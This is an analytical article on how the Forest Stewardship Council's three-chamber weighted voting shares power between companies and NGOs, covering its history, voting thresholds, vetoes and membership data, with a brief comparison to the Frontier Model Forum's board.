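# Chamber voting in the Forest Stewardship Council: how much power it gives NGOs, and how it compares with frontier AI industry bodies

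## What the FSC is and how it came to have three chambers

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) is an international non-profit organisation that sets rules for responsible forestry and owns a label for wood and paper from forests that follow them. Its members meet at least every three years in a General Assembly, FSC's highest authority. Each member joins one of three chambers (economic, social or environmental), and each chamber holds a third of the vote, according to FSC's *Governance* page. Timber companies therefore share control of the rules with non-governmental organisations (NGOs), non-profit groups that campaign or work for a social or environmental purpose. Industry associations seldom share control this way. For instance, the board of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of companies that build the most capable AI models, consists of representatives of its member companies.

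According to FSC's *2025 Annual Report*, certified forest now covers 171.4 million hectares, 7.4% more than a year earlier and slightly more than the area of Iran. Only about 8% of it is tropical, although FSC grew largely out of campaigns about tropical forests. FSC has just over 1,200 members, both people and organisations, in more than 90 countries. At the end of 2000 it had 357 members and 24.4 million hectares of certified forest, according to its review of research on its own effects (FSC 2009). Since then, the area has grown sevenfold and the membership has slightly more than tripled.

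### Rules, audits and the label

The rules begin with the Principles and Criteria, FSC's global requirements for forest management. According to a mid-1990s summary in the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on environmental diplomacy, managers must respect the law and Indigenous peoples' rights to use the forest, look after workers and local communities, conserve biodiversity, keep a written management plan, and conserve primary forest rather than replace it with plantations.

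FSC's requirements are too general to audit a particular forest against, so national working groups adapt them to each country. Kern (2004), in *Global governance through transnational network organizations*, describes these groups as smaller copies of the parent body, with the same three chambers holding equal votes. FSC has to approve a national standard before anyone can use it.

FSC leaves forest inspections to certification bodies, mostly private companies, which audit a forest against the national standard or, where none exists, against their own adaptation of the global one. They must consult local people, and the certificates they issue last five years. FSC decides who may audit. As examples of sanctions, Kern reports that a certifier withdrew the certificate of a forestry operation in Ukraine after serious violations, and that the Dutch certifier SKAL temporarily lost its own accreditation.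 Sawmills, printers and furniture makers need a separate "chain of custody" certificate, which links their products to certified forests. There are now 68,037 of these, compared with 1,678 for forest management.

Forest owners pay for certification. The cost weighs most on small owners, as Kern notes, though several of them can share a group certificate. Members pay FSC an annual fee, and in its early years FSC also relied on grants from foundations, the conservation organisation WWF, and the governments of Australia, Austria, Mexico and the United Kingdom.

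The FSC label guarantees less than many shoppers probably assume. FSC says labelled products come from forests managed to meet the social, economic and ecological needs of present and future generations. But the scheme's designers agreed in 1991 to avoid the word "sustainable" because they thought it too ambiguous, and since 1997 labelled products have not had to be made entirely of certified wood. *Some notes on the early years of FSC* (Synnott, 2005), a memoir by the organisation's first executive director, describes the first rule on mixed products. Recycled material could make up 75% of a product, and 30% of the remaining virgin fibre could come from uncertified forests, so certified fibre could be as little as 0.25 × 0.70 = 17.5% of the whole. Makers of chipboard and paper had argued that they could not reach 100% for years, and FSC's board concluded that excluding them would harm forests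 more than a weaker label would.

A company can hold a certificate without joining FSC, and a member need not hold one; FSC's *Global Governance & Staff* page for Australia and New Zealand describes membership as separate from certification. The voting system depends on this separation because NGOs usually have no timber operations to certify. If votes came with certificates, the holders of almost 70,000 certificates would have all the votes. The separation also means that a member's vote in the Assembly should not make an auditor more lenient. It was never complete for businesses, however. FSC (1999), a policy paper on roles within the organisation, required members of the economic chamber to commit to the Principles and Criteria and to have a significant part of their production forests certified.

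### Boycotts, a stalled proposal and a failed treaty

By March 1992, according to the chronology in Synnott's memoir, the FSC project already had a name, draft statutes and an interim board. Accounts of FSC's origins tend to start three months later, when governments at the United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro failed to agree on a forest treaty. Graf (2024), in *The Forest Stewardship Council in Chile*, calls FSC a key outcome of that conference, which does not fit Synnott's chronology very well.

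The refusal that prompted the founders to act had come in 1989 from the International Tropical Timber Organization (ITTO), an intergovernmental body of countries that produce and import tropical timber. Friends of the Earth in Britain had drafted a proposal to study how to identify and label timber from well-managed forests, and the British government submitted it. Malaysia strongly opposed it, with support from Indonesia and Cameroon, and the British delegation eventually removed certification and labelling from the stated objectives. According to Synnott, supporters of certification then decided to do it themselves. The failure at Rio still mattered because it left no treaty to wait for. Kern argues that FSC spread as quickly as it did partly because it filled the gap that governments had left.

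Meanwhile, the tropical timber trade was under pressure. Several conservation NGOs had been promoting boycotts since the second half of the 1980s, and in 1988 the European Parliament called on member states to suspend timber imports from Sarawak in Malaysia. The call failed, but it alarmed the trade. Sellers responded with their own labels, most of them worthless. A 1991 WWF survey of British wood retailers found more than 600 different claims of sustainability, and only three companies willing and able to substantiate theirs. The survey is cited in *Timber certification and the pursuit of credible claims*, by Cabarle and Ramos de Freitas, FSC's chairman and treasurer at the time.

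The first planning meeting, in San Francisco in April 1991, brought together seventeen people, all but three of them based in North America. Forty-three people from ten countries attended the next, in Washington in March 1992. Synnott's view of their motives is an impression, as he admits, because the minutes do not spell them out. He thinks everyone in San Francisco saw certification as an alternative to bans and boycotts, but for different reasons:

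| Group | What it wanted from certification |
|---|---|
| Timber traders and woodworkers | To go on selling tropical timber without helping to destroy the forests |
| WWF | An incentive for better forestry, in place of a general boycott that it considered blunt |
| Greenpeace and the Rainforest Action Network | A positive alternative, while keeping targeted boycotts available |
| Social NGOs such as Cultural Survival | Respect for the traditional rights of forest peoples |

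Some campaigners wanted a much narrower FSC. The World Rainforest Movement, an NGO network, wrote in March 1992 that it had understood FSC's main aim was to favour small community forestry and exclude large mechanised logging from the market. It therefore thought it bizarre to invite loggers at all.

### Toronto, October 1993

That dispute reached a crisis at the founding assembly. The organisers had invited 134 people with addresses in 24 countries, trying to balance North and South as well as social, environmental and economic interests. Kern counts 126 participants, while an FSC timeline lists 130 delegates; both give 26 countries. NGOs, companies and a few governments, including those of Canada, Ghana and Malaysia, sent representatives.

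As soon as the meeting opened, a large group of social and environmental NGOs from North and South protested against letting anyone with a commercial interest in timber take part in the decisions. Their targets included the British retailer B&Q, which had helped pay for the early planning and had a representative on the interim board. The German NGO Rettet den Regenwald had already circulated a paper predicting that FSC would fail and warning that at worst it would give the timber industry a "green veneer". Three decades later, Graf makes a similar criticism of FSC's record in Chile.

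The protest shrank during the meeting. Indigenous representatives from Brazil and Papua New Guinea found that they did not share a blanket opposition to logging in tropical forests, and some social NGOs came to accept that committed manufacturers and dealers deserved a voice. The remaining objectors abstained but did not walk out. Synnott saw this as the moment the meeting succeeded. He had helped draft the rules and was about to get the top job, so his account may reflect some relief.

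The participants then had to decide whether FSC should have members at all. The interim board had recommended a foundation, whose directors would choose their own successors. Its legal adviser, James Cameron, had warned that regular assemblies and an open membership would be slow and expensive, and might let one interest group take over. But the participants were unwilling to found an organisation in which they would have no further say. The interim board saw this and stood up together to vote for a membership association, and a large majority followed.

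### From a quarter to a third

The chambers were meant to prevent the takeover Cameron worried about. Any number of eligible members could join, but each chamber's share of the total vote stayed fixed. At first there were two chambers, an economic chamber with 25% of the vote and a joint social and environmental chamber with 75%. Each had a northern sub-chamber for richer countries and a southern one for poorer countries.

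Suppose 100 companies and 50 NGOs had joined, ignoring the split between North and South. With one vote per member, the companies would have held two thirds of the total vote. Under the Toronto formula, they would have held a quarter. Each company's vote would have been worth 0.25% of the total and each NGO's 1.5%, six times as much. If another 100 companies had joined, the companies would still have held a quarter, and each company's vote would have been worth half as much.

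Synnott calls the arrangement arbitrary and doubts that anybody thought it permanent. He had expected the weights to even out once FSC had earned its members' trust, and writes that they did. Kern dates the separate social chamber to 1996, when the joint chamber split in two. The 1999 policy paper refers to statutes revised in line with decisions made at the June 1996 General Assembly, though FSC did not register the revised statutes until March 1999. The equal three-way split of votes most likely comes from the same assembly.

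The consultations that FSC's founders held in about ten countries before Toronto offer a better explanation than trust alone. A widespread conclusion was that environmental, economic and social considerations should count equally in defining good forestry, which was hard to reconcile with a split of 25 to 75. Kern also traces the equal votes to FSC's aim of balancing the three interests. Social groups had their own reason to want a separate chamber. In April 2002 FSC had twice as many environmental members as social ones, so in a joint chamber with similar numbers, the environmental members could have outvoted the social members every time.

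The chambers took longer to gain equal representation on the board. The economic chamber had only two of the nine seats until a reform that members agreed in November 2002. Today the board has twelve members, four from each chamber, according to FSC's *Global Governance & Staff* page for the United Kingdom.

### What NGOs gave up, and what they got

The social and environmental side's combined share of the Assembly vote fell only from 75% to 66.7%, so its two chambers could still outvote business on a simple majority if they agreed. However, they would only just reach a two-thirds threshold, which a 75% bloc would clear easily, and any rule requiring every chamber's consent would give business a veto over motions the other two supported. The NGOs that had wanted to exclude companies altogether, or to reserve FSC for small community forests, had already lost that argument in Toronto.

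In return, the NGOs got a say over an industry that few NGOs have. The General Assembly's decisions on the statutes and the Principles and Criteria legally bind FSC. Certifiers have to consult local groups, which can also file complaints, and Kern points out that many countries give these groups no such rights in law. The NGOs also got companies to take part, without which there would have been very little forest to certify. NGOs that joined did not have to give up the threat of boycotts, which Kern regards, when it comes from outside the organisation, as a key factor in FSC's success.

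That makes it harder to tell what the votes achieved. NGOs have influence, as the term is used here, when their votes change a rule or its application from what it would otherwise have been. A strict rule alone does not show that the votes mattered. In the summer of 1993, after comments from an international federation of building and wood workers' unions, the drafts of the Principles and Criteria began to require compliance with specific conventions of the International Labour Organization. Synnott thinks this did much to win over trade unions and Indigenous peoples in several countries. The social side made this gain before it had a chamber to vote in.

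The other worry about the design is deadlock, meaning repeated failure to decide a matter that most members want decided. One rejected motion (a proposal put to the General Assembly, either to change the statutes or to direct policy) does not count, since an assembly has to be able to turn down bad ideas. Observers had doubts from the start. Staff of the accountants Coopers & Lybrand attended the 1996 General Assembly to gather material for the design of the Marine Stewardship Council, a similar label for fish. By Synnott's account, the meeting came close to "meltdown" over its own procedures and strong differences among members. The staff advised against a voting membership, and the new council did without one. Yet the same assembly took the decisions that led to FSC's revised statutes, so it was not deadlocked by this definition.

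## How votes are weighted, counted and blocked

FSC's current voting rules come from its statutes, which members last revised in October 2025, and from rules of procedure that members approve for each Assembly. Under these rules, a motion needs the support of all three chambers, so any one of them can block it.

### What one vote weighs

Every member casts one vote, but the votes differ in weight. Under FSC's *Statuts* (2025), the French version of the current statutes, each chamber has a third of the vote, split equally between its northern and southern sub-chambers, so each sub-chamber has a sixth of the total (16.7%) however many members it has. Both organisations and individuals can join, but the individuals in a sub-chamber can together hold at most 10% of its voting power.

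That leaves at least 90% for the organisations, which share it equally. When the individuals use their full 10%, the sum is:

*one organisation's share of the total vote = 0.9 × 1/6 ÷ number of organisations in its sub-chamber*

Each organisation's share of the total vote is 15% divided by the number of organisations in its sub-chamber. With 60 organisations, each has 0.25%. With 300, each has 0.05%. Size makes no difference, so a company that manages millions of hectares has the same vote as a small sawmill in the same sub-chamber. A tiny NGO can have a larger vote than either if its sub-chamber has fewer organisations.

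Individuals share at most 10% of their sub-chamber's sixth, or 1.67% of the total vote. If 40 people belong to the sub-chamber with 60 organisations, each person has about 0.042%, a sixth of an organisation's weight. With 60 organisations and only five individuals, the ceiling doesn't apply. All 65 members have an equal 0.256%, and the five people hold 7.7% of the sub-chamber's vote. The ceiling takes effect once the number of individuals exceeds a ninth of the number of organisations, which here means seven or more people. Employees and consultants of eligible organisations can join as individuals, so without a ceiling a large organisation could multiply its vote by signing up its own staff.

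A new member takes voting power only from others in its own sub-chamber, so a group recruiting allies would gain the most power by placing them in a small social or environmental sub-chamber. The statutes make this harder by requiring organisations in those two chambers to be non-profits, requiring applicants to have letters of support from two members, and letting existing members challenge applications.

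Members who together hold 5% of the voting power can call an Assembly without the board. In the examples above, that takes 20 organisations from the sub-chamber of 60, or 100 from the sub-chamber of 300.

FSC's *Motions Outcomes* (2025) lists a motion to adjust the voting percentages for individuals and organisations, and another to create a fourth, Indigenous chamber. Neither passed, so the three equal chambers and the 10% ceiling remain.

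### What a motion has to pass

FSC's rules of procedure for the 2025 Assembly set three tests: a quorum of more than 50% of the voting power in every chamber, a simple majority in every chamber, and two thirds of the vote overall. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the yes shares in the economic, social and environmental chambers. If there is a quorum, the motion passes when

*a* > 1/2, *b* > 1/2, *c* > 1/2, and (*a* + *b* + *c*) ÷ 3 ≥ 2/3

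The last condition is the same as *a* + *b* + *c* ≥ 2. Each chamber's yes share is the average of the yes shares in its northern and southern sub-chambers. If a motion gets 80% of the vote among northern companies and 30% among southern ones, the economic chamber's yes share is 55%, even if there are five times as many northern companies.

Abstentions count only towards the quorum. Suppose members with 30% of a chamber's voting power vote yes, members with 25% vote no, and the remaining 45% abstain. Everyone has taken part, so the chamber has its quorum. The yes share is 30 ÷ 55 = 54.5%, so the chamber approves the motion with the support of less than a third of its voting power.

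The formula assumes that a chamber keeps its full third of the vote however many of its members abstain or are absent. Article 23 of the statutes requires the Assembly to respect the chambers' weights at all times, but it also bases voting power on the votes actually cast. The natural way to reconcile these requirements is to scale up the votes cast in each chamber to a full third. But the rules of procedure could also mean that FSC adds up the voting power of everyone who voted yes or no. A chamber with many abstentions would then count for less than a third of the overall vote, although it would keep its veto.

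FSC's documents also differ slightly on the quorum. The rules of procedure define it by voting power, but FSC's *Voting at the GA 2025*, a guide for members, puts it at 50% plus one of the members in each chamber. FSC's *Estatutos* (2025), the Spanish version of the statutes, requires at least 50% of the members. The difference matters when a chamber has many more members from one region than the other. In a chamber with 300 northern and 60 southern organisations, 181 northern ones could make up a quorum by headcount. Even all 300 could not make up a quorum by voting power, because the North holds exactly half and the quorum is more than half. Voting power is probably the right measure, because the English version of the statutes prevails where translations conflict, and FSC's *Statutes* (2014), an older English text, also uses voting power.

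On that reading, a united sub-chamber could deny its chamber a quorum by staying away, but this would only delay the vote. FSC can extend the voting period, and if there is still no quorum, the statutes provide for a postal or electronic ballot within two months, which needs no quorum. The required majorities stay the same and depend on the votes cast, so members who also boycott that ballot give up the no votes that could have stopped the motion.

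The statutes also ask the Assembly to strive for consensus, which FSC defines as the absence of sustained opposition. The rules of procedure treat a motion that clears the thresholds as having no sustained opposition, so FSC can call a decision a consensus even when almost half of a chamber voted against it.

### Who can stop a motion

The table applies the formula to some possible results. The last column shows the outcome if FSC required two thirds overall but not a majority in each chamber.

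| Economic yes | Social yes | Environmental yes | Overall yes | Current rules | Two thirds only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 51% | 51% | Fails | Fails |
| 60% | 60% | 80% | 66.7% | Passes | Passes |
| 51% | 75% | 75% | 67% | Passes | Passes |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 83.3% | Fails | Passes |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 66.7% | Fails | Passes |
| 100% | 100% | 45% | 81.7% | Fails | Passes |

A motion with a majority in every chamber still fails if it gets less than two thirds of the total vote. If one chamber is 51% in favour, the other two must average at least 74.5% for the motion to reach that threshold. A motion that reaches two thirds also fails if any chamber lacks a majority in favour. For example, if two chambers are unanimous and exactly half of the third is in favour, the motion fails with 83.3% of the total vote.

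This means that a united sub-chamber, with a sixth of the vote, can defeat the other five sixths. If all the southern environmental groups vote no, for example, the yes vote in the environmental chamber cannot get above 50%, whatever the northern groups do. In a chamber with 300 northern and 60 southern organisations, the 60 could block a motion that all 300 supported.

However, a veto by one sub-chamber alone is fragile, because if everyone else in the chamber supports the motion, a single defector gives it a majority. In practice, the opponents would probably have some help from the other sub-chamber. If 80% of the southern vote and 25% of the northern vote go against a motion, 52.5% of the chamber's vote is against it and the motion fails.

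Opponents spread evenly across the chambers need twice as much voting power to defeat a motion as opponents concentrated in one chamber. Because they have no majority in any chamber, they need more than a third of the total vote. A motion that is mildly unpopular in every chamber is therefore more likely to pass than one that a single chamber strongly opposes.

All these shares refer to votes cast, so low turnout further reduces the voting power needed to block a motion. Suppose members with 60% of a chamber's voting power take part, and members with a third of that power abstain. That leaves 40% voting, so members with 20% of the chamber's voting power, or 6.7% of the whole organisation's, can block the motion.

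NGOs can block a rule but cannot impose one. Even if the social and environmental chambers vote unanimously for a stricter rule, giving it two thirds of the overall vote, it still needs more than half of the economic chamber. That majority does not have to include loggers. It might come from the retailers, manufacturers, consultants, certification bodies and community forest enterprises that the chamber also admits.

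Companies are in a similar position, except that they need the support of two other chambers. A proposal to relax a rule needs separate majorities among social and environmental members, so either group can block it. If NGOs are treated as one side and businesses as the other, the NGOs have two vetoes and the businesses have one. This count somewhat overstates the NGOs' power, since their two chambers can also veto each other's proposals.

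The value of a veto depends mostly on the rule already in force. NGOs can defend a rule they like by blocking any motion to weaken it, but blocking motions cannot strengthen a lax rule, which companies can keep by voting no. Either side can still use its veto to bargain, by offering to vote for something the other side wants. A list of the motions that NGOs blocked would be a poor measure of their influence, because it would leave out the concessions that proposers made to avoid being blocked.

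### Two thirds without the chamber test

FSC once used the simpler rule in the table's last column, or one very close to it. *Forest Stewardship Council Satutes*, an undated copy of an early version, required 66% of the voting power to adopt a resolution but did not require a majority within each chamber. It gave economic interests two of nine board seats, so it predates the 2002 board reform, but it may not predate the earlier change to three equal chambers.

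Under the original split, social and environmental members held 75% of the vote, so they could reach the 66% threshold without business support if at least 88% of their own vote was in favour (66 ÷ 75). With three equal chambers, the two NGO chambers hold 66.7% between them, which leaves almost no margin. A motion without business support would still pass if two organisations with 0.25% each voted no, but it would fail if a third did. FSC now puts the threshold at 66.66%, so a single NGO voting no would be enough to block such a motion, even with a weight of only 0.05%.

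A united economic chamber could therefore stop nearly any motion under either system, since at least one NGO would nearly always side with it. The chamber test matters mainly when a chamber is divided. Suppose 55% of the economic vote opposes a motion that everyone else supports. The motion would pass under a plain two-thirds rule, with 81.7% of the vote, but it fails under the current rules.

NGOs also benefit from the chamber test. Trade unions belong to the social chamber, and they might join timber companies in supporting a logging proposal that most environmental groups oppose. Under a two-thirds rule alone, the economic and social chambers could pass it over the objections of 55% of the environmental chamber. The chamber test lets a minority interest protect itself without being unanimous, but it also causes more motions to fail.

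### Getting a motion to the vote

A motion needs a proposer and two seconders, one from each of the other chambers, according to FSC's *Motions 2025* (2025). An environmental NGO therefore needs only one willing company and one willing social group to bring a proposal before the Assembly. A board-appointed Motions Committee then accepts or rejects the motions and negotiates mergers between similar ones. In 2025 members submitted 49 motions by the January deadline and the committee accepted 48, so it seems to have hardly used its power to reject. FSC's final list has 42 motions, and the other six were presumably merged or withdrawn.

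The order of debate matters, and motions to change the statutes come first. To rank the policy motions for the 2025 Assembly, FSC surveyed its members beforehand and gave every participating member an equal say. FSC explained that the statutes' weights are meant for voting on motions, not for setting priorities beforehand.

Counting every answer equally favours whichever chamber has the most members. If 200 companies, 100 social members and 100 environmental members answer the survey, the companies have half the say over the agenda but a third of the vote on the motions. Equal counting also helps individuals, whose answers count as much as those of organisations. Interest groups noticed the opportunity. *FSC 2025 members invited to prioritize motions* (2025), an article by the tropical timber trade association ATIBT, called the ranking a crucial step in preparing the agenda and set out the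 motions that ATIBT sponsored or supported.

FSC drops any motion that the Assembly does not reach, so a motion ranked low may never get a vote. Each debate usually takes about fifteen minutes. The proposer gets three minutes to speak, other members get two each, and FSC's staff give an assessment of what the motion would involve. Members can vote to cut a debate short, again by a simple majority of participants with no weighting by chamber, but the presiding officer can let the discussion go on.

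FSC (2025) reported that members voted on 36 motions in Panama City in October 2025, and listed another six as not voted on. The next ordinary Assembly may be three years away, though FSC can hold electronic ballots in between. The titles of the six motions do not suggest that one side lost out. They include motions to review FSC's role in offset markets, encourage certificate holders to buy certified supplies for their own use, and strengthen collaboration between chambers at General Assemblies. The survey could bias the agenda, but these six motions are weak evidence that it did.

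Amendments were harder to make. Proposers could revise their motions until 19 September 2025. During the Assembly week, the rules members had approved allowed changes to only three motions, one chosen by each chamber. Ten members from each chamber, all attending in person, had to sign in support. The proposer had to submit the request by Monday night and the new text by Wednesday night, and FSC had to distribute translations at least 24 hours before the rescheduled vote.

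After several members asked for more motions to be allowed, the board proposed raising the limit to six, two for each chamber, and keeping the requirement of ten signatures. FSC's *Amendments to Section 5.3 of the Rules of Procedure* (2025) made this change conditional on the members' approval. It also limited the board's review of amendments to whether they were legal and whether their proposers had followed the procedure. FSC's *Amendments to Section 5.2 of the Rules of Procedure* (2025) proposed exempting the motion on an Indigenous chamber from the ban on introducing new motions during the week.

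Ten signatures are much harder to collect from a chamber with few members attending in person. Members who join online can vote but cannot sign. If 200 economic members and 40 social members attend in person, the proposer needs signatures from one in twenty of the economic members and one in four of the social members. The signature rule still gives a chamber a weaker veto than the vote does, since 31 of the 40 social members would have to refuse to sign to block an amendment.

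Because amendments are limited, much of the bargaining takes place in the months before the Assembly. A proposer who learns during the debate that only 45% of the economic vote supports a motion cannot soften a clause and try again, unless the motion is one of the few open to amendment. Proposers would be sensible to find out much earlier what the most reluctant chamber would accept, and to write the motion to suit the members in the middle of that chamber.

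### Voting for someone else

Members who cannot take part may appoint another member as their proxy, in writing and before two witnesses. One member can represent up to five organisations and any number of individuals, from any chamber. A company could therefore cast an NGO's vote if the NGO appointed it as proxy. Proxy votes count towards the quorum.

The limit of five proxies keeps any one representative from collecting much power. If each organisation has 0.25% of the total vote, an organisation with five proxies controls 1.5%, including its own vote. Individuals have no such limit, but all the individual members in the six sub-chambers together have at most 10% of the vote. Even someone who held all their proxies would fall well short of the sixth of the vote needed to block a motion through a single chamber, and those votes would be spread across all three chambers.

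Proxies probably matter less than they used to. Members could debate and vote online at the 2025 Assembly, and the revised statutes provide for virtual and hybrid meetings. Members who travel can ask FSC for financial help, and those from the South get priority.

### The board

The board runs FSC between Assemblies. Its voting rule also protects each chamber, though with a slightly different threshold. Each chamber has four directors, two representing the North and two the South. The Assembly elects all twelve directors for four-year terms, filling six seats every two years, and directors can serve two terms in a row. Certification bodies, industry associations and government-controlled entities can belong to the economic chamber but cannot have a representative on the board.

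A quorum is ten of the twelve directors, including at least two from each chamber. The second requirement is redundant, because each chamber has four directors and at most two can be absent. The directors seek consensus, and if they cannot reach it, a decision needs at least seven yes votes, including at least two from each chamber. The chair has no casting vote. The October 2025 statutes keep this rule unchanged from the 2014 English text.

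Three of a chamber's four directors can therefore block a decision even if all nine other directors support it, because their chamber then has only one yes vote. They could also block it by not attending, because nine directors are too few for a quorum.

When everyone attends, two directors, such as the pair from one sub-chamber, cannot block a board decision by themselves. If a chamber's directors split two against two, the chamber still supplies the two yes votes required of it, and the decision passes if the other chambers provide five more. In the Assembly, however, an even split within a chamber defeats a motion, so a united sub-chamber can veto one.

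If two directors from the social chamber are absent, both remaining social directors must vote yes, so either can block the decision alone. Abstaining has the same effect as voting no, because the rule counts only yes votes. The statutes require directors to abstain when they have a conflict of interest, so a conflict can make a decision harder to pass even if the director would have supported it.

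The early statutes gave business much less protection on the board. Any seven of the nine directors made a quorum, and six votes were enough for a decision, so the seven social and environmental directors could have met and made decisions without the two economic directors.

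## Who sits in each chamber, and the balance between North and South

A member's voting power depends mostly on its sub-chamber. In mid-2025, an organisation in the southern environmental sub-chamber had six times the voting power of one in the northern economic sub-chamber. The admission process therefore affects the balance of power as well as the size of the membership.

### How a member gets in

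Applicants name the chamber they want to join. Under FSC's October 2025 statutes, an organisation sends the board a statement of support from its governing body, along with its statutes, annual reports or other information about its funding and activities. Non-profits must prove their status. Applicants to the economic chamber must describe their business and their forest operations or sources, name any parent company, and explain how they are, or will be, actively committed to FSC. They can ask the board to keep their financial information confidential.

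The applicant also needs letters from two members. At least one should belong to the chamber it wants to join, and preferably to the same sub-chamber. Existing members therefore have some control over who shares their voting power, and a reason to be selective, since every newcomer dilutes it.

The board then considers whether the applicant is acting in good faith, whether it faces social, environmental or legal complaints, and whether it supports FSC. It can consult FSC's partner organisation in the applicant's country. If the board thinks a complaint is substantial, it holds the application until the complaint is settled. Otherwise the board can admit the applicant provisionally.

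The board publishes new applications at least every six months. Members have six months to object in writing, with evidence and the backing of at least two members. If nobody objects, the application counts as approved, although the next General Assembly still has to confirm it. If there is an objection, the Assembly makes the final decision by vote.

An organisation's representative cannot also be an individual member or represent a second organisation. Employees of FSC and its national partners cannot join, but former leaders can. Synnott, the first executive director, is now an individual member in the southern economic sub-chamber, listed under Mexico. Kim Carstensen, who was director general at the 2017 Assembly, is in the northern economic sub-chamber.

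### 1,280 members in six groups

FSC's membership list for 31 July 2025 has 1,280 names, about half of them individuals (FSC, 2025). The shares in this table are calculated as if every member voted.

| Sub-chamber | Organisations | Individuals | One organisation's share of the total vote | One individual's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic North | 239 | 67 | 0.063% | 0.025% |
| Economic South | 175 | 190 | 0.086% | 0.009% |
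| Social North | 47 | 48 | 0.319% | 0.035% |
| Social South | 69 | 113 | 0.217% | 0.015% |
| Environmental North | 63 | 42 | 0.238% | 0.040% |
| Environmental South | 40 | 187 | 0.375% | 0.009% |

The economic chamber has 52% of the members and 65% of the organisations. FSC's membership page notes that a chamber's size does not affect its voting weight, but size does affect how many members it takes to use the chamber's veto. With full turnout, the smallest group that could block a motion would be 47 organisations in the environmental chamber (all 40 southern ones and seven northern ones), 55 in the social chamber and 202 in the economic chamber. NGOs therefore have fewer allies to persuade when they want to stop a motion, although the other side can also target each of them more easily.

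The 10% ceiling on individuals' votes applies in all six sub-chambers. It matters most in the southern environmental sub-chamber, where 187 individuals share 1.67% of the total vote and 40 organisations share 15%, so each organisation has 42 times the vote of an individual.

Motion 01/2025 proposed to adjust this division. Members must have voted it down, because it is on FSC's final list of 42 motions but is not among the 16 that passed or the six that never came to a vote. FSC shows the text of motions only to members, so outsiders cannot tell what percentages the proposers wanted. If the ceiling for individuals had doubled to 20%, the voting share of each individual in the southern environmental sub-chamber would have risen from 0.009% to 0.018%, and each organisation's would have fallen from 0.375% to 0.333%, with the sub-chamber's total unchanged.

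### Choosing a chamber

The economic chamber includes much more than logging companies. Among its members are IKEA, Home Depot, L'Oréal and the bank HSBC, as well as certification bodies such as SGS and Bureau Veritas, and many forestry consultancies. The natural resources departments of Michigan, Minnesota and Wisconsin also belong to it, although the statutes admit government-controlled bodies only on conditions the board sets. Several dioceses of the Church of Sweden are members too, presumably because they own forests.

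Non-profits can belong to any of the three chambers, and the boundaries are not always obvious. The Soil Association, a British charity, is in the environmental chamber, but its certification company is in the economic one. In Mexico, the community of Ixtlán de Juárez is a social member, and its vote weighs two and a half times as much as that of the community of El Tarahumar y Bajíos del Tarahumar, which is an economic member.

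A company would gain even more voting weight from a place in the environmental chamber. Brasilwood Reflorestamento S.A., judging by its name a Brazilian reforestation company, is listed in the southern environmental sub-chamber, even though the statutes reserve that chamber for non-profit organisations. The entry may be a mistake or date from older rules. If it is correct, Brasilwood's vote carries more than four times the weight it would have in the southern economic sub-chamber. The 40 organisations in the southern environmental sub-chamber also include three professional associations of foresters, two from Honduras and one from Turkey. Some of their members probably earn a living from logging, though the associations may also care a great deal about conservation.

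These cases help explain why the Assembly passed Motion 03/2025, on criteria for a protocol to assign new members to chambers, though they don't show that anyone has picked a chamber to gain votes. The board's three questions about an applicant do not include whether it has chosen the right chamber. Members have to report major changes that could affect their place, but somebody still has to decide which chamber a community sawmill or a foresters' association belongs in. The motion did not reassign anyone by itself, since FSC said after the Assembly that a team would draw up a work plan and timetable for each motion that passed.

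Related organisations can also join separately. Eleven members have "Suzano", the name of a Brazilian pulp producer, in their names and together hold about 0.9% of the total vote. Fourteen have the name of the certification organisation NEPCon, or its newer name, Preferred by Nature, and together hold just over 1%.

The environmental chamber has a much more powerful family, WWF. Twenty-one members carry its name, 16 in the North and five in the South. Together they have about 5.7% of the total vote, roughly as much as 90 organisations in the northern economic sub-chamber. That exceeds the 5% needed to call a General Assembly without the board, though WWF's offices need not vote alike. Because each chamber's share of the vote is fixed, such a family can gain votes only from other members of its own chamber, as Suzano does from economic members and WWF from environmental ones.

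### What the North–South split does

FSC's founders had good reason to worry about northern dominance, since most people at the first planning meeting were based in North America. The split protects southern members even if few join. If every northern member votes yes, a motion still needs a third of the southern vote to reach two thirds overall, and some southern support in every chamber. Southern members need the same support from northern members to pass a motion.

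The North-South split still protects the South, even though the South now has 774 of the 1,280 members (60%). Of those 774, 490 are individuals, and organisations hold at least 90% of the vote. The North has more organisations, 349 to 284. If FSC kept the chambers but dropped the split, northern organisations would outnumber southern ones by more than four to three in the economic chamber and more than three to two in the environmental chamber. The South would have more only in the social chamber.

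Voting power is equal between North and South but not between countries. Cameroon has 55 members and Sweden has 28, but all except four of Cameroon's members are individuals. Cameroon's members have about 1.6% of the total vote and Sweden's have about 2.6%.

North and South refer to national income rather than geography, so Australia and New Zealand are northern. Oddly, Latvia is southern while its neighbours Estonia and Lithuania are northern, so a sawmill in Riga would have a heavier vote than one in Tallinn. Chile and Hungary are also southern, although the World Bank classes both, and Latvia, as high-income. Multinational groups can have votes on both sides. For example, Stora Enso's Swedish forestry company votes with the North, and its companies in Brazil and Latvia vote with the South.

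The southern half of the economic chamber does not represent poor countries well. Brazil has 69 of its 175 organisations, including large pulp producers such as Suzano, Klabin and Eldorado. A plantation company in Brazil may want much the same from FSC as one in Portugal, while a community forest in Guatemala, in the same sub-chamber as the Brazilian company, may want quite different things. The North-South split can give southern companies a say in a decision without giving one to the people who live near their plantations, who have to rely on the social chamber.

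Seventeen of the 69 organisations in the southern social sub-chamber are Indian, and most of those are trade unions. Some represent forestry or wood workers, but others appear to represent coal miners and employees of an aluminium company. FSC's rules place trade unions in the social chamber, so their presence there is not evidence of misassignment. Together the 17 organisations have about 3.7% of the total vote, as much as 59 organisations in the northern economic sub-chamber. A fairly small number of recruits from one country can therefore change a sub-chamber substantially.

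### Equal votes and unequal means

The North-South split applies to voting, but most of the work on a motion happens before the vote. A motion's proposer and seconders must cover all three chambers, though all of them can be from the North. In 2025, a late amendment needed ten signatures from each chamber, and these could also have all come from the North. The board comes closer to equality at this stage, because each chamber must fill two of its four seats from the South.

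Language is another obstacle. For the Assembly originally planned for 2020, members could submit motions in English or Spanish, and the committee that reviewed them worked in English, according to its terms of reference (FSC, 2020). French is now an official language as well, and in 2025 FSC displayed motions on screen in all three. That helps members in Cameroon, Gabon and the two Congos, but not those in Indonesia or in Brazil, which has about a third of all southern organisations. Members voted down Motion 02/2025, which would have made Portuguese an official language.

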